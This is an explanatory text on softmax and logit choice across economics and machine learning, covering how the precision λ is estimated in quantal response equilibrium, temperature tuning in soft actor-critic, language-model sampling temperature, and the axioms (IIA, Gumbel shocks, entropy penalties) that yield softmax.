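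For an agent with an entropy bonus, which has no shocks, λ is the exchange rate between payoff and randomness. Bland and Turocy show that, when the opponents' behaviour is given, logit choices have the highest entropy of any choices that earn at least the same payoff. In that problem, λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the payoff requirement, which economists call a shadow price. With options worth 1 and 0 at λ = 1, the expected payoff is 0.731 and the entropy is 0.582. Raising the expected payoff by 0.01 lowers the entropy by about 0.01. At λ = 2, where the expected payoff is 0.881, the same gain would lower it by about 0.02. The temperature is 1/λ, the payoff given up per unit of entropy gained.

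### How economists estimate λ

Economists treat λ as an unknown fact about the people they study and estimate it from their choices. The usual method is maximum likelihood. Suppose that N people face the same options with known payoffs and that n(a) of them choose option a. The logarithm of the probability of these choices under the logit rule is

$$\ell(\lambda)=\sum_a n(a)\log P(a)=\lambda\sum_a n(a)u(a)-N\log\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}$$

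The best estimate is the λ that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_a P(a)u(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n(a)u(a)$$

The estimate of λ is the value at which the expected payoff under the logit rule equals the average payoff of the options that people chose. It is 0 if people do no better than they would by choosing at random, and infinite if they always choose the best option.

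Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, gives an example from a 1972 experiment. In a game called No Conflict, action A pays one unit more than action B whatever the other player does. People chose A 90% of the time, so the odds were 9 to 1 and the precision parameter λ was log 9 ≈ 2.197.

In most games, a player's payoffs depend on what the opponents do, and the opponents' behaviour also depends on λ. The researcher therefore solves for the quantal response equilibrium at each trial value of λ and calculates how probable the observed choices are in that equilibrium. The estimate is the value that makes those choices most probable. Solving for equilibrium can be slow in large games, so many researchers use a shortcut that Bajari and Hortaçsu introduced in 2005, in which they calculate each action's payoff against the opponents' observed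 behaviour, treat those payoffs as fixed, and fit λ as if each player faced an ordinary decision.

Bland and Turocy use data that Ochs published in 1995 to show that the two methods can give very different results. In Ochs's game, the row player chooses U or D and the column player chooses L or R. The row player wins 4 points at (U, L) and 1 point at (D, R). The column player wins 1 point at (U, R) or (D, L). In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses U half the time and the column player chooses L 20% of the time. The two players' points had different cash values, so McKelvey and Palfrey converted all payoffs to 1982 cents before fitting a common λ.

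| Rounds | Share choosing U | Share choosing L | λ from solving for equilibrium | λ from observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 1.856 | 1.007 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.568 | 1.518 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 3.306 | 3.344 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | infinite | 0 |

For the last four rounds, fitting a logit equilibrium to the observed shares gives perfect precision, because the shares were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium and no other logit equilibrium fits them better. Against the opponents' actual behaviour, the better action was U for the row player (worth 1.14 points, versus 0.715 for D) and L for the column player (which won 54.5% of the time, versus 45.5% for R). Both groups chose their better action less than half the time, so a method based only on whether people chose the better action gives a best fit of λ = 0.

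Small samples make estimates of λ very uncertain, even when the model is exactly right. In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) simulated the same game 100 times with a true λ of 1.5 and 50 choices per player. Solving for equilibrium gave estimates that averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17, and only half fell between 1.05 and 1.88. The shortcut's estimates averaged 1.35 and were lower than the equilibrium estimates in 86 of the 100 simulations. This bias varies between games. In a simulated auction with a true λ of 16, Bland and Turocy found that the shortcut's median estimate was 12.9, but in a similar auction where bidders valued the prize more highly, it was 15.0. An economist using the shortcut might conclude that bidders were less precise in the first auction when the difference came from the method.

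### How reinforcement learning sets α

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent chooses its temperature rather than estimating it. The simplest approach is to keep the temperature fixed. Another is to start with a high temperature to encourage exploration and lower it as the agent learns, which is called annealing.

A fixed temperature works badly when the reward scale varies between tasks or changes as the agent improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues report in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) that a poor choice of temperature can drastically reduce performance. They instead choose the amount of randomness and let the algorithm find the temperature that produces it. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (2023) states the problem as maximising the expected total reward, subject to the policy's entropy being at least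 H<sub>0</sub> at every step.

The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier on this entropy requirement, much as λ was the multiplier on a payoff requirement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the function that the algorithm minimises to find it:

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\,(\log\pi(a\mid s)+H_0)\big]=\alpha\,\big(H(\pi)-H_0\big)$$

where H(π) is the policy's average entropy over the states in the training data. The slope of J with respect to α is H(π) − H<sub>0</sub>. Each update moves α a small step against the slope, so α rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. Implementations often update log α instead, which keeps α positive. Haarnoja and colleagues found that this largely removed the need to tune each task separately.

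*Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (2019) adapts the algorithm to a finite list of actions, as in the examples here. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions. Continuous distributions can have negative entropy. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. With one action dimension, a policy that meets the target of −1 has the same entropy as a uniform distribution over an interval of width about 0.37.

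Designers often combine these approaches. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater vehicle to follow a pipeline, uses a target entropy of −1.8 but keeps the temperature α at or above 0.018. That minimum is specific to the task's reward scale. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) anneals the target entropy during training, and the temperature adjusts to follow it.

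### What happens when the stakes rise

An agent with a fixed λ and an agent with a target entropy can behave identically in one problem and very differently after a change of scale. Take two options worth 1 and 0, and give the second agent a target entropy of 0.582, which is the entropy of the softmax policy at λ = 1. Both agents choose the better option with probability 0.731. Now multiply the payoffs by ten, or divide them by ten:

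| Payoffs | Better option, fixed λ = 1 | Entropy, fixed λ = 1 | Better option, target entropy | α, target entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.731 | 10 |

When the payoffs rise to 10 and 0, the second agent's entropy at first falls almost to zero. This is below the target, so the algorithm raises α until the entropy returns to 0.582, at α = 10. The agent then chooses the worse option 27% of the time, as before, but each such choice now loses ten times as much payoff.

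Quantal response equilibrium predicts that people make an error less often when it would lose them more. An agent with a target entropy follows this pattern within a task but not between tasks. Soft actor-critic uses a single α for all states and matches the target on average over the states the agent visits. If the agent chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 half the time and between 10 and 0 the other half, an average entropy of 0.582 requires α of about 6.6. The agent then picks the better option with probability 0.54 when the stakes are low and 0.82 when they are high. Multiplying every payoff in the task by ten would change neither probability.

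A trained agent's final α mostly reflects the reward scale and the target entropy, so an agent with a low α is not necessarily more rational than one with a high α. Researchers can, however, learn about behaviour from a λ estimated from human choices, provided the payoffs are in known units.

### Is precision a stable trait?

Published estimates of λ vary between rounds and between games, so they don't look like measurements of a stable trait. If λ were one, a value from one game would predict the same people's behaviour in another once the payoffs were in the same currency. In Ochs's experiment, λ doubled between rounds 17–32 and rounds 33–48, possibly because of learning. McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 estimates, which Turocy reproduces or uses as starting points, are about 1.3 per 1982 cent for one zero-sum game with four actions per player and 0.25 per 1982 cent for another with five.

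A more direct test keeps the game the same and changes only the size of the payoffs. With λ constant, larger payoffs should have the same effect as higher precision. In Ochs's game, the equilibrium share choosing L is 0.405 at λ = 1.568 and 0.301 at λ = 3.306, so multiplying all payoffs by 2.1 at the lower λ should cause the same drop. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber ran such a test in 2000 with asymmetric two-by-two games whose only equilibrium was mixed, some of which differed only in payoff size. Their data gave little support for the predicted effect. Haile and colleagues add that the logit model failed to fit when both players had to share one λ, which led McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber to let λ differ between players.

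Differences between people can also explain why a single λ seems to change with the stakes. Golman considers a researcher who fits one λ to a population whose members have different ones. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one rises with λ along a curve that flattens as it nears 1. A person whose λ is below the average therefore lowers the population's rate of choosing the better option by more than a person whose λ is equally far above the average raises it. Golman proves that the single λ that reproduces the population's choices is below the average λ unless everyone has the same one.

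In the No Conflict game, the observed 90% could come from a population in which half the people have λ = 1.522 and the other half λ = 3.847. Their average is 2.685, well above the pooled estimate of 2.197. The pooled estimate also changes with the payoff gap, although neither group does:

| Payoff gap | Better option, λ = 1.522 | Better option, λ = 3.847 | Population average | Pooled λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
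| 0.1 | 0.538 | 0.595 | 0.566 | 2.676 |
| 1 | 0.821 | 0.979 | 0.900 | 2.197 |
| 5 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | 1.661 |

At small gaps, the pooled λ is close to the average. As the gap grows, the more precise people almost stop making errors, so nearly all the remaining errors come from less precise people, and the pooled λ approaches the lowest one in the population. Increasing the gap from 1 to 5 lowers the pooled λ by a quarter. A population like this would respond less to higher stakes than the pooled λ from a low-stakes game predicts. The failure that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found is in the same direction.

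The bias can be far larger. Golman also splits the same population into halves with λ of about 1.39 and 461, which again gives 90% in the original game. With payoffs 100 times smaller, the pooled λ would be about 108. Golman's proof covers only symmetric games with two actions, but simulations suggest that the bias is common in larger games. In 8,013 simulated games, the pooled estimate was below the true average 93% of the time, and overall it was 85% of that average.

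McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted agent quantal response equilibrium, their version of QRE for games with several moves, to data from four-move and six-move versions of the centipede game, in which the pot grows. Their *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (2015) reprints the estimates of λ, which are 1.70 (interval 1.54 to 1.87) for four moves and 0.61 (interval 0.55 to 0.64) for six. Its table compares the model's predicted rates with how often players who reached each move took the pot.

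| Move | Four moves, observed | Four moves, predicted | Six moves, observed | Six moves, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.246 | 0.007 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.315 | 0.065 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.215 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.754 | 0.938 | 0.527 | 0.478 |
| 5 | | | 0.732 | 0.842 |
| 6 | | | 0.846 | 0.980 |

(The erratum prints 0.527 for the fifth move as well, but by its own counts 97 games reached that move and 26 continued, which gives 0.732.)

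The intervals are far apart, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The larger prizes in the six-move game may be one reason. The pot doubles with every pass, so the largest prize in that game is four times the largest in the four-move game. If people judge payoff differences relative to the largest amounts in the game, λ (in units of 1/cent) should fall as the prizes grow, and it fell by a factor of 2.8.

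The model may also be wrong in other ways, and those errors then affect the estimate of λ. In both games it predicts that about a quarter of first movers will take the pot, but hardly any do. The erratum corrects the results of a model with a second parameter, which predicts first-move rates of 0.085 and 0.029, much closer to the data. Its estimates of λ are 3.31 and 1.33, about twice those of the first model. The same choices thus look much more precise when the model has another way to account for passing. An estimate of λ describes how well a given model fits a given group of people in a given game, and the evidence gives little reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

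### The temperature of a language model

Language models use the same softmax formula to choose the next token (a word or part of a word), with a setting called temperature, T, in place of α. The model computes a score z, called a logit, for each possible token. The sampling software then picks each token with probability proportional to exp(z/T).

The scores, however, need not be Q-values. A model trained only to predict text scores a token by how likely it is to come next, whether or not it leads to a good outcome. Suppose such a model plays a game by answering with one of two tokens, and the token for the worse action scores 2 while the token for the better action scores 1. At T = 1 the model picks the better action with probability 0.269, and lowering T to 0.5 reduces this to 0.119. For an agent whose scores are Q-values, a lower temperature always makes the better action more likely.

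Sampling temperature T translates into precision λ only when the model answers with a single token and each action's score equals c times its payoff plus a constant shared by all actions. In that case λ = c/T, so halving T doubles λ. If the model also favours one token for other reasons, such as its position in the list of options, halving T doubles the effect of that preference too. To measure a language model's λ, a researcher therefore has to vary the payoffs and see how the choices change, just as when measuring a person's.

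## Is the randomness a mistake, a hidden taste or a goal?

At least four explanations of random choice lead to the same softmax probabilities. An agent may misjudge its payoffs, have hidden tastes, save effort by not fully working out which option is best, or receive a reward for being random. Someone who only counts the agent's choices in a single decision can't tell which explanation is right. But the explanations differ on how well off the agent is, and therefore on whether it should be made less random.

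### Where the randomness could come from

An agent that misjudges payoffs sees each payoff plus a Gumbel error and takes the option that looks best, but it receives the true payoff. Haile and colleagues say the shocks in quantal response equilibrium can be interpreted as errors of this kind, which a player makes when calculating what a strategy is worth, perhaps because the calculation takes effort.

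The shocks can also be private tastes, as in McFadden's random utility model, so that the agent always takes the option that is best for it. Goeree and colleagues call this the more common view in economics. In a game, this view makes a QRE a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player knows their own payoffs but only the distribution of the others' payoffs, and responds optimally. According to Haile and colleagues, this requires that the players' shocks be independent of each other, that each player see only their own, and that everyone know the ordinary payoffs and the distribution of the shocks.

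In the two-location game at λ = 1, for example, each player chooses location 1 with probability 0.631, which makes location 1 better by 0.536 before any shocks. If the shocks are private tastes, the 36.9% of players who go to location 2 are those whose taste for it exceeds their taste for location 1 by more than 0.536, so they haven't made a mistake. Some forms of QRE can't be read this way, such as the one based on Luce's ratio rule, an example given by Goeree and colleagues.

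In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay derived the logit rule for an agent that doesn't know the payoffs but can learn about them by asking any questions it likes. Learning reduces the agent's net payoff by α times the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs, which is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions it needs.

Suppose one of two doors is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A guess earns 0.5 on average. At α = 1, finding out for certain reduces the payoff by log 2 = 0.693, leaving 0.307. The agent does best with an unreliable hint, which reduces the payoff by only 0.111 and leads to the better door 73.1% of the time, leaving 0.620 on average. This 73.1% is the logit probability for payoffs of 1 and 0. Matějka and McKay prove that the logit rule holds for any number of options if they all look alike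 beforehand. If some look better beforehand, the agent leans towards those.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reach a similar formula from the cost of computation. Their agent starts with default choice probabilities p<sub>0</sub> and pays to change them. They assume that narrowing down a set of possibilities costs more the less probable the remaining ones are, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Halving the possibilities twice must then cost the same as cutting them to a quarter at once, so the cost has to be logarithmic. (Compressing a gas at constant temperature takes work according to the same formula.) The agent maximises

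$$\sum_a p(a)u(a)-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

If p<sub>0</sub> is uniform, the solution is the logit rule, and the maximum value is the log-sum-exp value minus (log n)/λ, where n is the number of options.

Finally, a designer can reward the agent for entropy. Rawat and Rust doubt that this describes people, because it isn't clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. An artificial agent has whatever objective its designer gives it, and the usual reason for including entropy is exploration. Pitis also lists robustness, since a policy trained with an entropy bonus can cope better when an adversary changes the environment.

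### How well off is the agent?

When an agent with λ = 1 chooses between two options worth 1 and 0, adding a third option worth 0 lowers the probability of choosing the best one from 0.731 to 0.576, whatever the reason for the randomness. The table shows how the addition affects each kind of agent, and how much each would gain, in the original two-option choice, from two ways of having the decision made for it. The table assumes that shocks have mean zero and that the agent that gives up some payoff to gather information can't tell the options apart beforehand.

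| Agent | Value of choosing between 1 and 0 | Value after adding another 0 | Gain from always receiving the 1 | Gain from a lottery with the same probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges payoffs | 0.731 | 0.576 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Pays for information or computation | 0.620 | 0.453 | 0.380 | 0.111 |
| Has private tastes | 1.313 | 1.551 | −0.313 | −0.582 |
| Receives an entropy bonus | 1.313 | 1.551 | −0.313 | −0.582 |

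The third option gives an agent that misjudges payoffs another way to choose wrongly, whereas an agent with private tastes benefits when the shock to that option is large and can ignore the option when the shock is small. An economist studying whether people benefit from a wider range of products would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same sales figures, depending on what the shocks represent.

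*Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) separates these two cases by letting the agent choose a menu before choosing from it. If the choice of menu is just as noisy, an agent that expects to make mistakes picks the menu with the extra 0 about 46% of the time, while an agent with private tastes picks it about 56% of the time. The difference is small, so an experimenter would need many observations to detect it.

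The extra door also does harm under penalties on information and computation, but not always for the same reason. Ortega and Braun's agent starts from a uniform default, so it incurs a penalty for shifting probability away from the new door, even if that door is obviously bad. Matějka and McKay's agent loses only because it can't tell the new door from the others. If it knew that the new door was worthless, it would never choose it, and the agent's value would stay at 0.620.

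Fudenberg and Strzalecki's *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (2015) allows for attitudes in between. At λ = 1, the agent values a menu of n options at its log-sum-exp value minus κ log n, where κ measures dislike of large menus. κ doesn't affect what the agent picks from a given menu. At κ = 0, the agent welcomes every extra option. At κ = 1, its values match those of Ortega and Braun's agent with a uniform default, and it would rather not have options worse than its current average. In the example, the agent prefers the shorter menu if κ is above 0.587.

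Improving an option can also harm an agent that misjudges payoffs. Suppose its options are worth 3 and 0, and the worse one rises to 1. The agent now chooses the worse option 11.9% of the time instead of 4.7%, and its average payoff falls from 2.858 to 2.762. Ke shows that every model of mistakes that includes the logit rule as a special case has this problem. If the randomness comes from private tastes, the same change raises the agent's expected value from 3.049 to 3.127. An agent that gives up some payoff to get information can be harmed by extra options, but Matějka and McKay point out that higher payoffs never make it worse off.

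### Would the agent pay to have its randomness removed?

Suppose a device always hands over the option worth 1. An agent that misjudges payoffs would pay up to 0.269 for it. An agent that pays for information would pay up to 0.380, because it would also save the 0.111 it spends on that information. An agent with private tastes would refuse the device unless someone paid it at least 0.313, because it sometimes prefers the other option.

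If the device chooses by lottery with the agent's own probabilities, 0.731 and 0.269, nothing changes for the agent that misjudges payoffs. The agent that incurs a penalty for information gains, because it gets the same results without the penalty. The agent with private tastes loses 0.582, because the choice no longer matches the shocks.

An agent with an entropy bonus loses the same amount, because the bonus doesn't reward randomness from the environment. So neither device distinguishes private tastes from an entropy bonus. This is expected because the bonus equals the average shock that an agent with private tastes receives.

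### Does the choice repeat?

If an agent faces the same decision twice in a row and its tastes haven't changed, it should choose the same option both times. An agent that follows a softmax policy makes a new draw each time, so with options worth 1 and 0 at λ = 1, its two choices agree only 61% of the time. An agent that misjudges payoffs should repeat its choice if it keeps its first judgement, but may switch if it forms a new one.

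*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) tested whether people vary their choices deliberately. Participants chose between lotteries, and one randomly selected round determined their pay. When the same question came up three times with other questions in between, 90% of participants gave different answers at least once. Changing moods or fresh errors could explain that, but 71% also varied their answers when they saw a question three times in a row and knew in advance that it would repeat. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had varied their answers said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

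This is evidence against stable private tastes and against a single settled misjudgement, but as Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, it doesn't rule out tastes that change from one moment to the next. It shows that many people randomise on purpose, but gives little support to an entropy bonus with a fixed temperature. Under softmax with a fixed temperature, how random a choice between two options is depends only on the difference in their values. In the experiment, people varied their answers almost only when neither lottery was clearly better, and differences in expected utility were a poor predictor of when they did so. In a follow-up with stakes ten times as high, about half of the participants varied their answers to one of these questions, much as in the main experiment. At a fixed temperature, higher stakes should have made them more consistent unless they valued the two lotteries almost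 equally.

### Scores with and without the bonus

A maximum-entropy agent is random because its designer included an entropy bonus in the objective, so no experiment is needed to explain the randomness. The designer still has to decide whether to count the bonus when measuring the agent's performance. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually report reward alone, because the reward defines the task and the bonus is there mainly to make the agent explore.

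In the bus engine example, the highest possible discounted reward, starting from low mileage, is 5.34. The softmax policy at α = 0.1 earns 5.27, because it sometimes keeps a high-mileage engine that it should replace. With the entropy bonus included, its score is 5.38. A manager would conclude from that figure that the policy did better than the best possible one. The bonus also depends on α, so it would distort comparisons between agents with different temperatures, or with an agent that has no bonus.

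Reward alone behaves more sensibly as the temperature changes. Pitis proves that the reward earned by the optimal softmax policy never falls when precision rises. Let R<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>1</sub> be the expected discounted reward and entropy of the best policy at a low temperature α<sub>1</sub>, and R<sub>2</sub> and H<sub>2</sub> those of the best policy at a higher temperature α<sub>2</sub>. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature, so

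$$R_1+\alpha_1H_1\ge R_2+\alpha_1H_2,\qquad R_2+\alpha_2H_2\ge R_1+\alpha_2H_1$$

Adding these gives (α<sub>2</sub> − α<sub>1</sub>)(H<sub>2</sub> − H<sub>1</sub>) ≥ 0, so the higher-temperature policy has at least as much entropy. The first inequality then gives R<sub>1</sub> − R<sub>2</sub> ≥ α<sub>1</sub>(H<sub>2</sub> − H<sub>1</sub>) ≥ 0. These inequalities assume that both policies are exactly optimal, so an agent that is still learning may get more reward at a higher temperature.

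### The conflict with expected utility theory

Counting the bonus as part of the agent's value also conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Its independence axiom requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery between X and a third outcome Z to one between Y and Z with the same probabilities. Together with the theory's other axioms, this implies that a lottery's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, so a lottery can't be worth more than its best outcome.

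A softmax choice between options worth 1 and 0 at λ = 1 is a lottery with a 73.1% chance of 1. Its expected utility is 0.731, but its log-sum-exp value is 1.313, which is more than the best outcome. If both options are worth 1, every mixture of them should also be worth 1, but with the entropy bonus an even mixture is worth 1.693.

The conflict comes from the entropy bonus, not the softmax probabilities. In Ke's model, the agent's true preferences satisfy the independence axiom, but it can still make logit choices because it sometimes fails to pick what it prefers. Matějka and McKay's agent maximises expected payoff minus a cost. An agent with private tastes also maximises expected utility if its payoffs include the shocks. An entropy bonus that represents only a liking for randomness can't be justified in any of these ways.

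Pitis replies that expected utility theory should apply at chance nodes, where the environment picks the outcome, but not at choice nodes, where the agent does. Pitis therefore restricts the independence axiom to lotteries over deterministic plans, where nature draws the plan before it starts. The value of a choice node is then a separate question, and it can be higher than the average value of the node's options.

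On this view, the bonus is the value of being able to choose. In the example, an imposed lottery is worth 0.731 and the agent's own choice with the same probabilities is worth 1.313, a difference of 0.582. Pitis argues that an agent should like its own random choice at least as much as an identical lottery, because it could still change its mind. For instance, an agent that is still learning can adapt its choices to new estimates, which a lottery fixed in advance doesn't allow. Further axioms, including independence of irrelevant alternatives, make this value equal to the entropy bonus.

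In Ke's model, by contrast, the ability to choose has no value in itself. The agent cares only about which outcomes it gets and how likely they are, so it treats a menu exactly like the lottery that its own choices from the menu would produce.

Evidence from people doesn't clearly support Pitis. For some questions, Agranov and Ortoleva let participants pay a small fee to have a simulated coin choose between the two lotteries, and 29% gave up the choice this way at least once. They may have wanted a truly random answer and found it hard to produce one themselves. Pitis's axioms are in any case meant for designing agents, not for describing people. The experiment does suggest that deliberate randomising conflicts with the independence axiom in people too. Participants who varied their answers more also tended to violate the axiom in the Allais paradox, a set of lottery choices in which many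 people violate it.

The weak point in Pitis's argument is the axiom that improving an option can't make a choice node worse, which implies that adding an option can't either. But adding an option can leave an agent that misjudges payoffs worse off, as the drop from 0.731 to 0.576 shows, so the axioms exclude such an agent. Pitis concedes that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable, and that familiar reasons for randomising, such as exploration and robustness, don't determine the softmax formula or the size of the bonus.

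Pitis suggests that noisy estimates might be the missing explanation. An agent that repeatedly picks the largest of several uncertain values may end up with errors that are roughly Gumbel, and these would produce both softmax choices and the log-sum-exp value. But then the shocks are mistakes, and the log-sum-exp value is an overestimate. In the example, the option the agent picks has an estimated value of 1.313 on average, but its true value averages 0.731.

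## Which assumptions lead to softmax, and what happens when they fail?

Softmax comes from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. With at least three options and independent payoff shocks drawn from the same distribution, IIA holds only if that distribution is Gumbel. If the shocks are replaced by a penalty on the agent's choice probabilities, with one term per option, IIA holds only if the penalty is negative Shannon entropy. The equivalence between noisy payoffs and an entropy bonus therefore matches one noise distribution from a large family with one penalty from an even larger family. Other noise distributions also have matching penalties, but they produce different choice probabilities.

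### From constant odds to exponentials

Suppose that the odds between any two options depend only on the difference in their payoffs:

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=\psi\big(Q(a)-Q(b)\big)$$

The function ψ is the same for every pair and every set of options. Pitis calls this condition Policy IIA. Luce's original condition was weaker, because it required only that the odds between two options not depend on the other options.

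With three options, the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c must equal the odds of a against c. If a is better than b by x, and b is better than c by y, then

$$\psi(x)\,\psi(y)=\psi(x+y)$$

This is Cauchy's multiplicative equation. If an advantage of one unit gives odds of 3 to 1, an advantage of two units must give 9 to 1, and half a unit must give √3 to 1. The same reasoning gives ψ(r) = ψ(1)<sup>r</sup> for every fraction r. If better options are always more likely, ψ is above 1 for positive differences, so the equation implies that ψ is increasing. An increasing function that satisfies this formula at every fraction must satisfy it at every real number. Writing ψ(1) as e<sup>λ</sup> gives ψ(x) = e<sup>λx</sup>, which is the logit rule.

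With only two options, the odds of a against b must be the inverse of the odds of b against a, and many functions satisfy that. For example, if each payoff has an independent normal shock with standard deviation 1, a one-unit advantage gives odds of 3.17 to 1, and a two-unit advantage gives 11.7 to 1, which is more than the square of 3.17 (about 10). But when options worth 2, 1 and 0 are all available, the odds of the best against the worst must equal the odds of the best against the middle times the odds of the middle against the worst. At least one pair must therefore have different odds than when the agent chooses from that pair alone, which violates IIA.

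Pitis points out that this matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people usually compare two responses at a time. Such comparisons may follow the logit rule, but IIA does not imply that they do.

### Why Gumbel and why Shannon?

L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model of noisy comparison used normally distributed noise, mainly because the normal distribution was common in statistics. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, asked which distributions would give Luce's rule. If the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, and the experiments include choices among three options, only the Gumbel distribution does. If the experiments include only choices between two options, another distribution also gives exactly logistic choice probabilities, but its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott doubts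 that anyone would base a theory of choice on it.

The theorem holds only if the shocks are independent. Adding the same random amount to every option's payoff does not change which option is chosen, so Gumbel shocks plus a common normal shock also lead to softmax, although the combined shocks are neither independent nor Gumbel.

Yellott also found a weaker condition that only Gumbel shocks satisfy. Suppose a person chooses between coffee, tea and milk at two tables, one with a single cup of each and the other with k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should be the same at both tables. If every cup has its own shock, only the cup with the largest shock matters for each drink. The largest of k Gumbel shocks is another Gumbel shock, shifted up by (log k)/λ. The shift is the same for all three drinks, so the choice probabilities stay the same.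 The largest of k normal shocks varies less as k grows, so differences in payoff matter more. With two drinks worth 1 and 0 and normal shocks of standard deviation 1, a person takes the better drink 76% of the time when there is one cup of each, but about 95% when there are 100.

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, answer the same question for penalties. Their agent chooses probabilities to maximise

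$$\sum_a p(a)Q(a)-\sum_a c(p(a))$$

where c is a convex function. The entropy bonus is the case c(p) = (1/λ)p log p. If every option has positive probability, the maximum requires Q(a) − c′(p(a)) to be the same for all options, so c′(p(a)) − c′(p(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b). Under the logit rule, the payoff difference is (1/λ) log(p(a)/p(b)). The slope c′(p) must therefore be (1/λ) log p plus a constant, and integrating gives (1/λ)p log p plus terms that do not affect choice. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that IIA allows no other penalty of this kind when the data cover a rich enough set of options.

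Costly information leads to a similar family. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) extends Matějka and McKay's result for options that look alike beforehand. With a broader class of information costs, the agent chooses as if it had a penalty of the form above. Its choices follow the logit rule when the cost is the expected fall in entropy, as in Matějka and McKay.

### What Pitis's theorem assumes

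Pitis's theorem starts from neither shocks nor a penalty. It derives the softmax policy and the entropy bonus together, from conditions on how the agent chooses and on how it values a set of options. There are four axioms, which apply to problems with at least three actions:

- The agent follows expected utility theory for lotteries over deterministic plans.
- It ranks two plans that start with the same action as it would rank them after taking that action.
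- IIA holds for the policy, as above, and also for values. Value IIA requires an option's probability to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it, through the same function for every menu.
- Better options are more likely, and improving an option never lowers the value of the menu.

In the earlier example with A, B and C worth 1, 0.5 and 0 at λ = 1, the menu's log-sum-exp value is 1.680. Without A it is 0.974, a loss of 0.706. The function that Value IIA requires turns out to be

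$$P(a)=1-\exp(-\lambda\times\text{loss})$$

which gives 0.506, the softmax probability of A.

The proof relies on the fact that a menu's value can't depend on the order in which its options are added. Let f(p) be the value that an option adds when the agent chooses it with probability p from the enlarged menu. Starting with a and adding b must give the same total as starting with b and adding a, so Q(a) + f(P(b)) = Q(b) + f(P(a)). Applying the same argument to a third option leaves only f(p) = −(1/λ) log(1 − p). In the example, A alone is worth 1. The agent chooses B from A and B with probability 0.378, so adding B raises the value by 0.474. The agent chooses C from all three with probability 0.186, so adding C raises the value by another 0.206. The total is 1.680, which is the log-sum-exp value, even though none of the axioms involves entropy.

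The result depends heavily on Value IIA, as Pitis acknowledges. Without it, the same softmax probabilities are compatible with several values for the menu. An agent that misjudges its payoffs gets 0.660 on average. Ortega and Braun's agent with a uniform default has a value of 0.582, because it subtracts log 3 from the log-sum-exp value. Value IIA excludes both agents because the same loss in value would have to correspond to two different probabilities. If all options are equally good, removing one results in zero loss for either agent, but an option's probability is 1/2 in a menu of two and 1/3 in a menu of three.

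Value IIA can be replaced by a more familiar condition, that the slope of the menu's value with respect to an option's payoff equals the probability of choosing that option, together with the condition that removing an option is equivalent to lowering its payoff without limit. An agent with private tastes meets both conditions, so Value IIA is reasonable for an agent that benefits from having options. It is much less convincing for an agent whose random choices are mistakes.

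### Other noises and other penalties

Without IIA, adding an option can change the odds between two others. The table shows the odds of choosing A, worth 1, over B, worth 0.5, before and after adding D, worth 1.2, under five rules. The ε-greedy rule, common in reinforcement learning, takes the best option with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks uniformly from all the options.

| Rule | Odds of A against B | Odds after adding D |
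|---|---|---|
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Independent normal shocks, standard deviation 1 | 1.76 | 1.95 |
| Penalty c(p) = −log p | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| Penalty c(p) = p²/2 | 3 | infinite |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 19 | 1 |

Normally distributed shocks give the probit model. When D is available, A and B need larger shocks to be chosen. Very large shocks are rarer under a normal distribution than under a Gumbel distribution with a similar spread, so adding D makes B, which has the lower payoff, even less likely to be chosen relative to A.

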